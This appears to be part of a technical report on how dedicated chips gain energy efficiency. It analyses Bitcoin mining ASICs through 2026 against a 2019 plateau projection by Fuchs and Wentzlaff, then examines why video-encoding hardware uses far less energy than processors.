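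The total cost includes the data centre and electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. On these assumptions, the most efficient server is also the most expensive to own, because its extra silicon costs more than the electricity it saves. If electricity were more expensive or silicon cheaper, the best voltage would be lower. Raising the voltage much above 0.6 V did not even make the servers cheaper to build, because the extra cooling and power equipment cost more than the silicon saved.

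Owners can still trade some speed for energy efficiency after buying a machine. Bitmain, a Chinese manufacturer, lists a 288-chip machine at either 27 TH/s and 57 J/TH or 16 to 18 TH/s and 50 J/TH. The slower setting gives up at least a third of the speed to save 12% of the energy per hash. Taylor estimates that lowering the voltage keeps an ageing machine profitable for a few extra months. These adjustable settings also make advertised figures hard to compare because, as the Bitcoin Wiki warns, a manufacturer can quote either a high speed or a high efficiency for the same chip.

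Low voltage also makes design gains harder to measure. Between the first and last columns of the table, energy per hash falls by more than half, but hashes per second per square millimetre fall by a factor of 6.6. A comparison by area, such as the one behind Fuchs and Wentzlaff's CSR of 1.7, would make the more energy-efficient server look much worse unless it corrected for the slower clock.

### Adders and registers

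SHA-256 consists largely of 32-bit additions, so the choice of adder affects both speed and power. The simplest kind, the ripple-carry adder, needs the carry from each bit before it can finish the next, as in addition on paper. A carry-lookahead adder computes the carries in parallel, which is faster but takes more circuitry. Each round also has to add several numbers together. Carry-save adders keep the carries as a separate number until the end, so only the last addition has to pass them from bit to bit. These are textbook circuits, and the blog post *Faster SHA-256 ASICs using carry reduced adders* lists them among the techniques already published for SHA-256 hardware.

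Registers offer a larger saving because a mining pipeline has so many of them. Most chips build registers from flip-flops, which store a new value at each tick of the clock. A flip-flop usually consists of two simpler circuits called latches. Intel instead used single latches in the hashing pipeline, with three clock signals that activate in turn so that data can't pass into the next stage too early. WikiChip Fuse reports that this reduced the power used by the registers and clock by up to 50%.

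Intel also changed the compressor and expander. According to Intel's *ISSCC 2022* (2022), a summary of the company's conference papers, a "look-ahead" compressor reduces the capacitance that the circuit has to switch. Intel replaced the usual expander with two parallel ones running at half the clock frequency, which improved energy efficiency by 10%.

### Accepting some wrong hashes

Most cryptographic hardware has to be right every time, since one faulty signature can expose a secret key. In mining, an error only wastes one attempt, as it did on graphics cards run too fast. If a wrong hash looks like a win, the controller recomputes it and discards it. An error can also make the chip miss a real win and lose the miner a block, but the chance of missing any given win is no greater than the share of hashes the chip gets wrong.

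Vilim, Duwe and Kumar (2016) proposed circuits that take advantage of this in *Approximate Bitcoin Mining*. An adder that occasionally gets a long carry wrong can be smaller and faster than an exact one, so more fit on a chip. They also proposed running the circuits too fast to guarantee that every result is correct. They calculated that approximation could raise profits by up to 30% over a commercial Bitmain chip, according to Brave New Coin's *Approximate mining could increase bitcoin mining profits by 30 percent research shows*.

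The error rate must stay low, however, because a correct attempt needs two correct hashes in a row, a point also made in a discussion on Cryptography Stack Exchange. If 2% of single hashes are wrong, about 4% of attempts fail. The two hashes together take about 1,200 additions, so for 95% of attempts to succeed, each adder can make a mistake only about once in 24,000 additions. The 30% is a calculated potential, not a measurement on a finished chip.

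Intel accepted errors more cautiously. Its firmware regularly tests the chip's 258 hashing engines and turns off those that fail. The remaining engines can then run at a higher clock speed, for 15% more performance, according to eeNews Europe's *Intel details bitcoin mining chip*.

### Power supply and cooling

Low voltage makes power harder to deliver, because the same power requires more current. An Intel mining chip that uses 7.5 watts at 0.355 V draws 21 amperes, and a circuit board with 75 such chips connected in parallel would need nearly 1,600. The usual solution is to place voltage converters next to the chips, but they cost money and waste about a tenth of the power.

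Miners can avoid most of these converters by connecting chips in series. Intel arranged the 75 chips on each board in 25 groups of three and supplied 8.875 V to the whole chain, so each group received 0.355 V. This reduced the current through the board to about 63 amperes. The design works only if all the chips draw nearly the same current, which they do in mining because every chip repeats the same calculation without pause. Intel reports a 5% gain in efficiency. The gain was larger in simulations by Magaki and colleagues, where energy use fell from 508 to 444 J/TH and total cost of ownership fell by 15%.

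Cooling determines how much power a machine can use before its chips overheat. Magaki and colleagues simulated a board with 16 chips and found that staggering the rows removed about 65% more heat than a plain grid. Enclosing each column of chips in an air duct removed another 15%. Splitting the same area of silicon into more, smaller chips also helped because it spread out the heat. Better cooling mainly lets each machine compute more hashes per second and has less effect on the energy per hash.

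### Three published designs

The American start-up CoinTerra designed its Goldstrike 1 mining chip in eight months (Merritt, 2014, *Bitcoin ASIC in Chips-to-$ Race*). The company went bankrupt in January 2015, according to a later note on the article. The chip had 16 groups of deep pipelines and needed so little outside data that a slow serial connection was enough (Tech Design Forum, *Thermal limits challenge Hot Chips power pair*). Heat was the harder problem, and according to Cryptonewz (2013), a machine with four of the chips used liquid cooling.

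| Design | Node | Voltage | J/TH | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstrike 1 | 28 nm | 0.765 V | under 600 | Target before launch |
| Server by Magaki and colleagues, lowest total cost | 28 nm | 0.49 V | 508, or 444 with chips in series | Simulation of a whole server |
| Intel Bonanza Mine | 7 nm | 0.355 V | 55 for the chip, 57 for the system | Reported by Intel |

The Goldstrike target comes from a company announcement on Design & Reuse, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The pipeline by Magaki and colleagues uses about 1,600 J/TH at 1 V, so it would use about 940 J/TH at 0.765 V, before losses in the power supply. To meet the target, CoinTerra's circuits would have had to be more than a third more efficient on the same node. The 0.765 V figure also dates from before production, as does the 1.4 GHz clock speed that Cryptonewz gives with it. When CoinTerra presented the chip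 in 2014, the clock speed was 1 GHz.

Intel's number is more reliable, but it flatters the chip because it divides average power, 7.5 watts, by top speed, 137 GH/s. At the lowest speed, 116 GH/s, the same power would mean 65 J/TH. Several reports give the full machine's power use as 3,600 watts for 40 TH/s, or 90 J/TH, but 3,600 watts is the limit Intel designed the machine for. Hashrate Index's *Let's Talk About Intel's Bitcoin Miner, the Bonanza Mine ASIC* gives 2,293 watts, which agrees with the chip's figure.

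Intel told Hashrate Index that Bonanza Mine was an exploratory product from 2018. According to specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Intel Details Its Bitcoin-Mining 'Bonanza Mine' Chips and 3,600-Watt Miner* (2022), by the time of the presentation Bitmain had one machine that used 29.5 J/TH and a newer one that used 21.5 J/TH. Moyer's *Intel Blockscale Boosts Mining Profit* reports that Intel's second mining chip reached 26 J/TH. The Bonanza Mine presentation is therefore useful for its unusually detailed account of the circuits, but not as evidence of the best that designers could do in 2022.

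### Which gains can designers repeat?

AsicBoost, skipped rounds, better registers and series power can each improve efficiency only once. Later chips can keep these gains, but a designer can't remove the same round or converter twice. Together they roughly double the hashes per joule. AsicBoost gives 1.25 times as many, skipping rounds about 1.06, Intel's half-speed expanders 1.10 and series power 1.05 to 1.14, which multiply to between 1.5 and 1.7. If registers and clock took half of a chip's power, Intel's latches would multiply this by up to another 1.33. The combined figure is an overestimate, because AsicBoost and the half-speed expanders save some of the same energy.

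Lowering the voltage helps more than all of these. Switching at 0.355 V takes 4.5 times less energy than at 0.75 V, the voltage used by the part of Intel's chip that handles communication.

Designers can reconsider the voltage with each new node, because newer transistors reduce the amount of silicon needed to run at low voltage. Magaki and colleagues' most efficient 28 nm server needed 9,420 square millimetres of silicon for 1 TH/s at 0.40 V. Intel's 7 nm chip needs 100 to 120 square millimetres for the same speed at 0.355 V. Smaller transistors explain only part of this, because even if the node labels were true lengths, going from 28 to 7 would fit just 16 times as many circuits in the same area. Most of the rest probably comes from transistors that stay fast at very low voltage. The saving is therefore due both to the factory and to the designers, who made the circuits work at that voltage.

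Makers of the most competitive mining chips draw their circuits by hand instead of assembling them from a standard library. They have to redraw the circuits for each new manufacturing process, which keeps the advantage of hand design but brings no new gain.

Voltage cannot keep falling at the same pace either. Lowering it from 1.05 V, the voltage of ASICMiner's first chip, to 0.355 V reduced switching energy by a factor of almost nine. A further drop to 0.30 V would reduce switching energy by a factor of only 1.4, and leakage would offset part of that saving.

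## Did mining efficiency then advance only as fast as the manufacturing process?

For the first few years of dedicated mining chips, mining efficiency advanced at nearly the same pace as the manufacturing process. Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared mining hardware by hashes per second per square millimetre of silicon and by hashes per joule. By area, ASICs improved almost 600-fold while the physical capability of their chips rose about 300-fold, so CSR, the part of the gain that better transistors don't explain, about doubled. CSR fell when they measured efficiency by energy.

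The paper's data end with 16 nm chips from 2016. There are now ten more years of evidence, and the best machines of 2026 use about a tenth as much energy per hash as the Antminer S9, Bitmain's main product of 2016.

### The 2019 measurements

These figures differ slightly from the paper's other set, a 510-fold gain and a CSR of 1.7, apparently because of the baselines and rounding. The 510 comes from a timeline that starts with a 130 nm ASIC from late 2012 and counts that chip as 1, while the 600 comes from a wider comparison that includes CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs and counts an AMD Athlon 64 processor as 1. The gain would rise from 510 to nearly 600 if the weakest ASIC in the wider set were slightly worse than the 130 nm chip, or the best slightly better than the last chip on the timeline. Fuchs and Wentzlaff don't reconcile the two figures, but the difference matters little.

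The best ASIC computed about 600,000 times as many hashes per square millimetre as the Athlon CPU, and 600 times as many as the weakest ASIC. The weakest ASIC must therefore have been about 1,000 times ahead of the Athlon, a gain that came from the change of platform.

CSR for energy efficiency was more uneven. It rose among the earliest ASICs, on 130 and 110 nm, dropped sharply, then rose again among chips on 28 and 16 nm. The drop came when miners moved from 110 to 28 nm in 15 months, a move that normally takes four steps (90, 65, 40 and 28 nm) of two or three years each. The 28 nm chips did use less energy per hash, but CSR fell because the transistors had improved faster than the designs. A hurried first design is unlikely to get the most out of a new process. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute the rush to electricity, which had become the main cost of mining and made expensive new nodes worth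 buying.

While designers stayed on similar manufacturing nodes, they improved mining efficiency by more than better transistors alone would have, but they lost more than this extra gain when they moved to a new node. A comparison that starts with the first chip on a new node can therefore show a design gain that only recovers that loss.

### From 98 to 9.5 joules per terahash

The table lists whole machines and counts all the power they draw from the wall. The S9, for example, draws 1,323 watts to compute 13.5 TH/s, so it uses 1,323 ÷ 13.5 = 98 J/TH. The last column gives the same efficiency in gigahashes per joule (GH/J), where higher is better.

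| Machine | Year | Node | Cooling | J/TH | GH/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon (first ASIC machine) | 2013 | 110 nm | Air | 6,700 to 9,100 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Bitmain Antminer S9 | 2016 | 16 nm | Air | 98 | 10 |
| Antminer S19 XP | 2022 | 5 nm (reported) | Air | 21.5 | 47 |
| Antminer S21 | 2023/24 | 5 nm (reported) | Air | 17.5 | 57 |
| Antminer S21 Pro | 2024 | 5 nm (reported) | Air | 15.0 | 67 |
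| Bitdeer SEALMINER A2 | 2024 | Not stated | Air | 16.5 | 61 |
| SEALMINER A3 Pro Air | 2025 | Not stated | Air | 12.5 | 80 |
| Canaan Avalon A16XP | 2025 | Not stated | Air | 12.8 | 78 |
| Antminer S23 | 2026 | Not stated | Air | 11 | 91 |
| Antminer S23 Hydro | 2026 | Not stated | Liquid | 9.5 | 105 |
| SEALMINER A4 Pro Air | 2026 | Not stated | Air | 10.9 | 92 |
| SEALMINER A4 Pro Hydro | 2026 | Not stated | Liquid | 10.9 | 92 |
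| SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro | 2026 | Not stated | Liquid | 9.45 | 106 |

Mining efficiency improved very quickly at first, then more slowly. Between the Avalon and the S9, energy per hash fell by a factor of 68 to 93 in about three and a half years, so hashes per joule grew roughly 3.5-fold a year. From the S9 to the S19 XP, they grew 4.6-fold in six years, or 29% a year. From the S19 XP to the air-cooled S23, which ASIC Miner Value's *Bitmain Antminer S23 (318Th/s)* dates to January 2026, they nearly doubled in three and a half years, or about 21% a year.

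(The starting point varies between accounts. TheEnergyMag's *The Hidden Message of Bitmain's S23 Rollout* (2025) puts the first ASIC miner of 2013 at 1,200 J/TH. That is far too good for the Avalon and fits the first 28 nm machines better.)

The newest liquid-cooled machines are too close in efficiency to rank. Bitmain unveiled the S23 Hydro in May 2025, rated at 580 TH/s and 5,510 watts, or 9.5 J/TH, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Unveils S23 Bitcoin Miner Touting 9.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2025). The A4 Ultra Hydro came out in April 2026 at 9.45 J/TH, but Bitdeer (2026) allows a tolerance of 5% either way, so an individual machine could use anywhere from 9.0 to 9.9 J/TH.

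Cooling also complicates comparisons. The S23 Hydro gets 16% more hashes per joule than the air-cooled S23. Liquid keeps the chips cooler, which reduces leakage, and it replaces the machine's fans with pumps and radiators that often sit outside the machine and aren't counted in its power rating. ViaBTC's *Best Bitcoin Miners in 2026* notes that the Hydro's 9.5 J/TH rating also assumes coolant entering at 35°C. Liquid cooling doesn't always improve efficiency, though. Bitdeer's A4 Pro Air and A4 Pro Hydro both use 10.9 J/TH, but the Hydro is twice as fast. The safest way to track improvements in the chips is to compare air-cooled machines with each other.

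Comparing machines with bare chips is also misleading. In March 2025, Bitdeer (2025) reported 9.7 J/TH for its SEAL03 chip in prototype tests. The A3 machines built around that chip use about 12.5 J/TH, or 29% more. The test ran the chip in a low-voltage, "ultra power-saving" mode, while a machine on sale has to run faster and also loses energy in its power supply and fans. Comparing the 2025 chip test with the 2026 A4 Ultra Hydro would suggest that Bitdeer had improved by 3% in a year. The gain between the air-cooled A3 and A4 machines is 15%.

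The average efficiency of all the machines in use is a poor measure of chip design at any given time, because it improves when owners scrap old machines as well as when designers make better ones. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining firms with nearly half of the world's hashing speed and found an average of 28.2 J/TH in June 2024, a 24% improvement in a year. Machines coming onto the market at the time used about half as much energy per terahash. Speed per machine is no better as a measure, because newer machines also tend to be bigger and draw more power. Bitdeer (2026) reports that the average machine in its own mines went from 145 to 300 TH/s in the year to June 2026.

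### Which node is each chip on?

Separating gains in design from gains in manufacturing requires knowing a chip's process node, and makers of mining chips have become secretive about it. Bitdeer mentions only "advanced process nodes" for the A4 and names TSMC as the manufacturer of the SEAL03. Bitmain publishes ratings for the S23 without naming the node.

The evidence for which manufacturing process the older Bitmain machines used is mostly second-hand. D-Central's *Best Bitmain Miners for Maximum Efficiency 2026*, a dealer's guide, describes Bitmain's chips as going from 16 nm to "current 5nm processes", and the newest machines it mentions are the S21 series. Dealers usually describe the S19 XP as a 5 nm machine. That fits its date, since TSMC began volume production of 5 nm chips in 2020 and of 3 nm chips only in 2022.

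The S23 probably uses a newer node, and 3 nm is the best guess. The most advanced mining chips had reached 3 nm by 2024, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. TSMC's 2 nm process is unlikely because it entered volume production only in late 2025, months after Bitmain announced the machine's specifications. The alternative is an improved 5 nm process.

### Gains on a single node

The S19 XP, S21 and S21 Pro offer the cleanest test because they are all air-cooled, come from one manufacturer and, if the dealers are right, have 5 nm chips. Energy per hash fell from 21.5 J/TH in the S19 XP to 17.5 in the S21 and 15.0 in the S21 Pro, so hashes per joule rose 1.43-fold in about two years. If efficiency could improve only with the node, the three would be about equal. Even if the S19 XP turned out to be on an older node, the S21 Pro would still compute 17% more hashes per joule than the S21.

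That is around 20% a year, almost the same pace as from the S21 Pro to the S23, when the node probably did change. A strict version of the plateau, in which dedicated chips improve only when they move to a new manufacturing process, is therefore wrong for mining.

It is harder to say how much of the 1.43-fold gain came from design. Factories refine a node for years after introducing it, so the S21 Pro's transistors may be somewhat better than the S19 XP's even though both nodes have the same label. Lower voltage could also explain much of the gain. In simulations by Magaki and colleagues, lowering the voltage saved servers about as much energy with unchanged circuits, but required two to three times as much silicon. Bitmain could in principle have got its whole gain this way.

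Prices weakly suggest that mining efficiency advanced faster than the manufacturing process. Cambridge Judge Business School lists the S21 Pro at $6,318, or about $27 per TH/s at its rated speed of 234 TH/s. Early buyers of the S23 Hydro paid $30 per TH/s, or $25.50 after discounts. If each efficiency gain required two or three times as much silicon, on a node that costs more per square millimetre, the price per TH/s should rise. But demand was poor in 2025, and Bitmain may have kept prices down by accepting thinner margins.

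The model behind CSR assumes the normal voltage for each node, so CSR counts any savings from running a chip far below that voltage as a design gain. For mining chips this is partly fair, since designers had to make the circuits work at about 0.35 V, but part of the savings comes simply from buying more silicon.

A second same-node comparison is at 7 nm. Intel's Bonanza Mine system used 57 J/TH, while Bitmain already had a machine that used 29.5 J/TH, probably also with 7 nm chips. If so, Bitmain's design computed nearly twice as many hashes per joule on the same node. Intel's chip dates from 2018 and was the company's first attempt, so the gap reflects Intel's inexperience as well as the chip's age.

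By 2025 such gaps had become small. Among air-cooled machines, Bitdeer's A3 Pro Air used 12.5 J/TH and Canaan's A16XP, which went on pre-order that October, used 12.8 (TheEnergyMag's *Canaan Launches A16 Series Bitcoin Miner With 12.8 J/TH Efficiency* (2025)). MicroBT's M72S used 13.5, and D-Central gives the same figure for an immersion-cooled Antminer S21 XP. So four manufacturers were within 8% of each other. One would expect this if, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued, a fixed calculation has few good layouts and everybody eventually finds them. One would also expect it from companies that buy from the same few factories and sell to customers with similar electricity prices, because the same voltage would then suit all of them.

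### The projection for 5 nm chips

Fuchs and Wentzlaff made a numerical prediction for mining, which is a stricter test than the general idea of a plateau. It comes from the two curves that they fitted to the best chips:

straight line: gain = α × potential + β

logarithmic curve: gain = α × log(potential) + β

The energy estimate assumes a 5 nm chip running at 1.4 GHz. Its die area is 11.1 square millimetres, the smallest of any mining chip in the data, because smaller chips are more energy-efficient.

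| | Logarithmic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes per joule | 24.4 GH/J | 82.1 GH/J |
| The same in J/TH | 41 | 12 |
| Further gain over the best chip in the data | 1.4 times | 5 times |

The logarithmic curve failed, because miners have beaten its limit of 41 J/TH. The S19 XP, at 21.5 J/TH, was already almost twice as efficient as that limit, and the S21 Pro was 2.7 times as efficient. This is a problem for the paper because Fuchs and Wentzlaff thought the logarithmic curve was generally the better fit for energy efficiency. They reasoned that a designer can raise speed just by adding parallel circuits, while saving energy requires simpler circuits and other compromises.

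The straight-line projection was much more accurate. No Bitmain machine reported as 5 nm uses less than 12 J/TH. The projection is for chips, while the machines' ratings are for whole systems, so the ratings need a small downward correction. Intel's system used only 4% more power than its chips, but voltage converters alone can waste 10%. On that basis, the S21 Pro's 15.0 J/TH corresponds to 13.5–14.4 J/TH at the chip, and the S21 XP's 13.5 J/TH to 12.2–13.0 J/TH. The best 5 nm miners therefore came very close to the optimistic limit projected in 2019.

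A plateau in CSR would also produce roughly this straight line. If the line passes near zero, hashes per joule rise in proportion to the chip's physical potential, and CSR stays constant. The best designs of 2016 would therefore have reached about 12 J/TH if moved to 5 nm with their design unchanged.

The gain from the S19 XP to the S21 Pro therefore looks like catching up. The S19 XP, the first 5 nm machine, fell well short of what its transistors allowed, and its successors made up most of the difference. Something similar had happened with the early 28 nm miners. Mining chips may improve for several years on one node and still show little or no growth in CSR from 2016 to 2024.

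This conclusion depends on the starting point. The S21 Pro is 6.5 times as efficient as the S9, which used 98 J/TH, and that is more than the fivefold rise that the straight line allows. But the best chip in the 2019 data did about 17 GH/J, or 60 J/TH, a figure obtained by dividing the projected limits by the projected gains. Compared with that chip, the S21 Pro's improvement is only fourfold, or a little more after correcting for losses in the machine. The second comparison is fairer because it compares the best of each period, but the 60 J/TH may be a manufacturer's claim for a bare chip in a slow, efficient mode, which would make later progress look too small.

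The machines of 2026 exceed the projected limit of 82 GH/J. The S23 Hydro reaches 105 GH/J and the air-cooled S23 reaches 91, but this is to be expected if they use 3 nm chips. None of these makers says how much its chips gained from the node. TSMC's promised improvement for its A14 process is equivalent to about 1.3 times as much work per joule as on the previous node, which is a reasonable estimate for one modern step. Dividing the S23 Hydro's 105 GH/J by 1.3 gives 81, almost the same as the 2019 limit. If the S23 uses 5 nm chips instead, the Hydro's entire 28% excess would be attributed to design, and even the optimistic end of the projection would have been too low.

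The same method gives a rough CSR for the years since the S19 XP. The air-cooled S23 does 1.95 times as many hashes per joule as the S19 XP. If one node step accounts for a factor of 1.3, the remaining factor is 1.5, or about 12% a year for three and a half years. Part of that remaining gain comes from the catching up on 5 nm described above. If the S23 had somehow gained two node steps, the remaining factor would be only 1.16.

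Mining's record is quite different when measured by hash rate per unit of chip area. The 2019 projection for 5 nm was 20 to 178 GH/s per square millimetre. That was 2 to 20 times the best chip in the data, which must have reached 9 or 10. Intel's 7 nm chip needs 100 to 120 square millimetres for 1 TH/s, which is only 8 to 10 GH/s per square millimetre. The newer node brought no improvement on this measure because Intel runs the chip at a low voltage, which saves energy but reduces speed. Extending the 2019 series, with its 600-fold gain, to modern chips would make CSR collapse even though the chips had become much better for their owners. Makers also rarely publish the area of their newest chips, so only the energy series can continue.

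### Bitdeer's plan for a 5 J/TH chip

Bitdeer, which came late to chip design, is a useful case because it published its efficiency targets in advance. Its June 2024 roadmap promised a SEAL03 chip at 10 J/TH and then a SEAL04 chip at 5 J/TH. When Bitdeer showed the SEALMINER A2 in October 2024 at 16.5 J/TH, Bitmain and MicroBT were already shipping machines as efficient as 13.5 J/TH, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Debuts SEALMINER A2 Bitcoin Miner with 16.5 J/TH Efficiency*.

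It met the first target, since the SEAL03 reached 9.7 J/TH in testing. The second target would have doubled efficiency in one generation. Moving to the next manufacturing process improves efficiency by a factor of about 1.3, so the design would have had to contribute another factor of 1.5, about as much as Bitmain seems to have gained from design between 2022 and 2026.

The Cambridge report took plans like this seriously. Its chart of expected hardware, which uses data from the trade publication TheMinerMag, goes from 12.0 J/TH in 2024 to 11.5 in the second quarter of 2025 and 5.5 in the fourth. The report says that improvement had slowed as the technology matured, that progress had picked up again since 2023, and that rapid advances might continue if manufacturers hit their targets.

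Bitdeer missed the last target on its roadmap, 5 J/TH for the SEAL04 chip. The A4 series, which uses that chip, arrived in April 2026 at 10.9 J/TH for the standard models and 9.45 for the best. Bitdeer called this the "successful fulfillment" of its roadmap, although it had produced a machine with the chip without reaching the planned efficiency. The target was for the chip alone, while the A4 figures are for the whole machine. If the A4 loses the same share of its power between wall socket and chip as the A3 did, 9.45 J/TH for the machine means about 7.3 for the chip, nearly 50% more than planned. With the same losses, a 5 J/TH chip would have made a machine of about 6.5 J/TH.

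In its air-cooled machines, Bitdeer improved hashes per joule by 32% from the A2 to the A3 and by 15% from the A3 to the A4. The first gain came partly from catching up with Bitmain and MicroBT. After it caught up, Bitdeer gained no more than moving forward one manufacturing node could provide. We would expect Bitdeer to miss its target if efficiency had plateaued, and it had strong commercial reasons to succeed, but one company's failure can't prove that no better design exists.

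### Fewer buyers for better chips

The 3 nm chips from Proto, the mining division of the payments company Block, may be the most efficient mining hardware but see little use. In the second quarter of 2026 Core Scientific, an American mining company, paid $41.9 million to cancel an order for about 15 million TH/s of them. CoinShares, an investment firm, called the chips the "most efficient mining hardware ever produced", according to Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*, but that phrase is not a measurement that can be compared with figures for the S23 or the A4. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining ASIC Machines for 2026* ranks a liquid-cooled Antminer of the S23 generation first.

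Miners' low income explains the cancellation. In June 2026 they earned a record low of $27.70 a day for each 1,000 TH/s, according to CoinShares. With electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, each J/TH costs $1.44 a day per 1,000 TH/s, so a machine must stay below about 19 J/TH to cover its electricity. The S19 XP no longer does, and the S21 barely does. A machine at 9.45 J/TH spends $13.60 a day on electricity per 1,000 TH/s and keeps about half of its income. Even so, TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Unveils 9.45 J/TH Miner as Bitcoin Hashprice Remain Under Pressure* reported that operators were holding back on new purchases when the A4 came out.

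Their reason is that equal percentage gains in efficiency save less and less money. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, replacing an S9 with an S19 XP saves about $40 of electricity a year for each TH/s. Replacing an S21 Pro with an S23 Hydro, a gain of nearly 60% in hashes per joule, saves about $2.90. At $25.50 to $30 for each TH/s, the new machine would take nine or ten years to pay for itself through lower bills. The benefit is larger for an operator with a fixed power supply, because a more efficient machine produces more hashes from the same megawatts. But CoinShares estimates that AI data centres make about three times as much profit per megawatt as mining, and several listed miners are converting their sites.

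Drawing a new chip by hand for each node is expensive, and a manufacturer recovers that cost only if miners keep replacing machines that still work. Mining chips could therefore improve more slowly in the next few years even if designers still have good ideas.

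## Why does dedicated hardware handle video with so much less energy?

Unlike Bitcoin mining, which repeats one short calculation on a few dozen bytes, video compression involves several different calculations on far more data. Some of these calculations are hard to run in parallel, but dedicated circuits can still compress video with hundreds of times less energy than a processor. In 2010, a group of engineers traced where the processor's energy goes.

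Video needs compression because the raw pictures are so large. At 1280 × 720 pixels (720p), 30 frames per second and 12 bits per pixel, one second of video takes about 332 million bits. A streamed version usually takes a few million. A video codec is a standard for compressing and decompressing video. H.264 dates from 2003 and plays on almost any device, while VP9 and AV1 are newer. Meta's *MSVP* (2023), which describes the company's own video chip, estimates that each generation of codecs compresses about 50% better than the last but takes ten times as much computation.

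### What a codec does

An encoder divides each frame into blocks, which in H.264 measure 16 × 16 pixels, and processes them like this:

1. Predict the block, either from a similar patch in an earlier frame or from neighbouring blocks in the same frame. Subtracting the prediction from the real block leaves a small difference, the residual.
2. Transform the residual into coefficients. Each one measures the strength of a particular pattern, from broad shading to fine stripes, and most of them are close to zero.
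3. Quantize the coefficients, which means dividing them by a step size and rounding. With a step of 10, the values 83, 12, −4 and 2 become 8, 1, 0 and 0. A decoder can only turn these back into 80, 10, 0 and 0.
4. Apply entropy coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones.
5. Rebuild the block from the rounded coefficients, smooth the edges between blocks with a filter, and keep the result for predicting later frames.

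Quantization is the only one of these steps that loses information. A larger step size makes the file smaller and the picture worse. The encoder and decoder have to predict from the same pictures, and the decoder never has the original frames, so the encoder rebuilds each block.

The search for a similar patch is the easiest part to run in parallel, because the encoder can compare a block with many positions at once. Transforms can also run in parallel, since they work on each block separately. Prediction within a frame is harder to parallelize because it needs the neighbouring blocks first. Entropy coding is serial. H.264's most effective method, CABAC, adjusts its probabilities after every symbol, so it can't finish a symbol until it has processed the previous one. Hardware designers partly get around this with a pipeline, where one circuit entropy-codes a block while others predict the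 next ones.

In *Warehouse-Scale Video Acceleration* (2021), a paper on Google's video chip, Ranganathan, Stodolsky and colleagues explain that a codec standard specifies only how to decompress a file. The decoder has to follow that specification exactly, because a slight error in one pixel would carry into every later frame predicted from it. Two correct H.264 decoders therefore produce identical pictures from the same file, just as two mining chips produce identical hashes from the same input.

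An encoder is free to search, provided that a standard decoder can read the result. It can try thousands of ways to divide and predict a block, or take the first reasonable one. *Efficient video processing at scale using MSVP* (2023), a technical paper on Meta's chip, gives the cost that a thorough encoder tries to minimize:

J = D + λR

D is the picture's distortion, R is the number of bits, and λ sets how much extra distortion the encoder accepts to save one bit. Because of this search, encoding often takes orders of magnitude longer than decoding.

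Energy efficiency is easier to measure for decoders than for encoders. Pixels per joule is a fair measure for decoders of the same codec, since they all do the same job. An encoder can improve its pixels per joule just by searching less, but this produces larger files or worse pictures.

### Turning a processor into a video encoder

In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (2010, revised 2011), Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues customized an ordinary processor step by step for H.264 encoding at 720p until it came close to an ASIC.

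A Pentium 4 running highly optimized software used 2,023 millijoules to compress each frame of video, while a published ASIC used about 4, or 500 times less. The researchers scaled the ASIC's figure from 180 nm to 90 nm to match the Pentium's, so better transistors explain none of the difference. The comparison favours the Pentium, because its software took shortcuts in the search and compressed the video 20% less well.

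For the experiment itself, the researchers used four simple processors from Tensilica, a company whose customers can add their own instructions to its designs. Each processor handled one stage of the encoder. Before any customization, this system also used about 500 times as much energy as the ASIC. (The paper gives 8.6 billion instructions per frame at 140 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, each. That comes to 1.2 joules, only 300 times the ASIC's 4 millijoules. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the 500 is best treated as a round number.)

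| Stage | Parallel or serial | Share of energy at the start | Speedup from general-purpose improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion search in whole pixels | Parallel | 52% | 15 times |
| Motion search in fractions of a pixel | Mostly parallel | 40% | 30 times |
| Prediction within the frame, transform and quantization | Partly parallel | 6% | 10 times |
| Entropy coding (CABAC) | Serial | 1.7% | 1.1 times |

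Only about 5% of the processor's energy went to its arithmetic units. Eliminating the energy used to fetch and decode instructions would have improved efficiency by less than a third, because data storage, pipeline registers and control also used energy. If everything except arithmetic had used no energy, efficiency would have improved 20-fold, and the ASIC would still have been 25 times more efficient. The arithmetic units were also larger than the task required. They used around 5 picojoules per operation, while the 8-bit to 16-bit operations in H.264 need less than one.

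The first round of changes used techniques also found in general-purpose processors. Wide (SIMD) instructions applied one operation to 8, 16 or 18 pixels at once, and the processors could issue two or three operations per cycle. Narrower arithmetic units cut the energy of each operation to a quarter. The researchers then fused common sequences of operations into single instructions, limited to two inputs and one output to fit the existing registers. This reduced energy by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes made the system 14 times as fast and 10 times as energy-efficient, but it still used 50 times as much energy as the ASIC.

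### Why wide instructions were not enough

Motion search consists almost entirely of tiny operations. If an encoder tries 1,024 positions for each block, and each position takes 256 subtractions, one per pixel, then a 720p frame of 3,600 blocks takes about 940 million subtractions. Each subtraction needs only a few tenths of a picojoule, but an ordinary instruction uses 140 picojoules.

If 20 subtractions share one instruction, each still has 7 picojoules of overhead, many times the energy of the subtraction itself. If 256 share one, the overhead falls to about half a picojoule each, roughly what the subtraction uses. This is a simplification, since a wider instruction uses more energy than a narrow one. After the first round of changes, about 90% of the processors' energy still went to overhead.

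Much wider instructions don't solve the problem, because ordinary registers can't supply the data. When the search moves by one pixel, 240 of the 256 pixels in the patch stay the same. Hardware designed for this would keep those pixels and load only the 16 new ones. An ordinary wide register has no simple way to do that, so the processor has to reload the patch or rearrange it with extra instructions. Either way, the extra work uses up much of the energy that the wider arithmetic saves.

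### Instructions built for one task

In the second round, Hameed and colleagues combined arithmetic with local storage designed for each stage. They called the resulting operations "magic" instructions because a compiler could hardly have found them in the program code.

For the whole-pixel search, the processor has 256 units that each compute the difference between two pixels. A set of registers feeds all 256 at once and can shift the patch by one pixel in any of four directions in a single cycle. The units add up their results immediately, so the processor doesn't have to store each difference. This stage became 200 to 300 times as efficient as it was at the start and came within a factor of three of the ASIC's efficiency.

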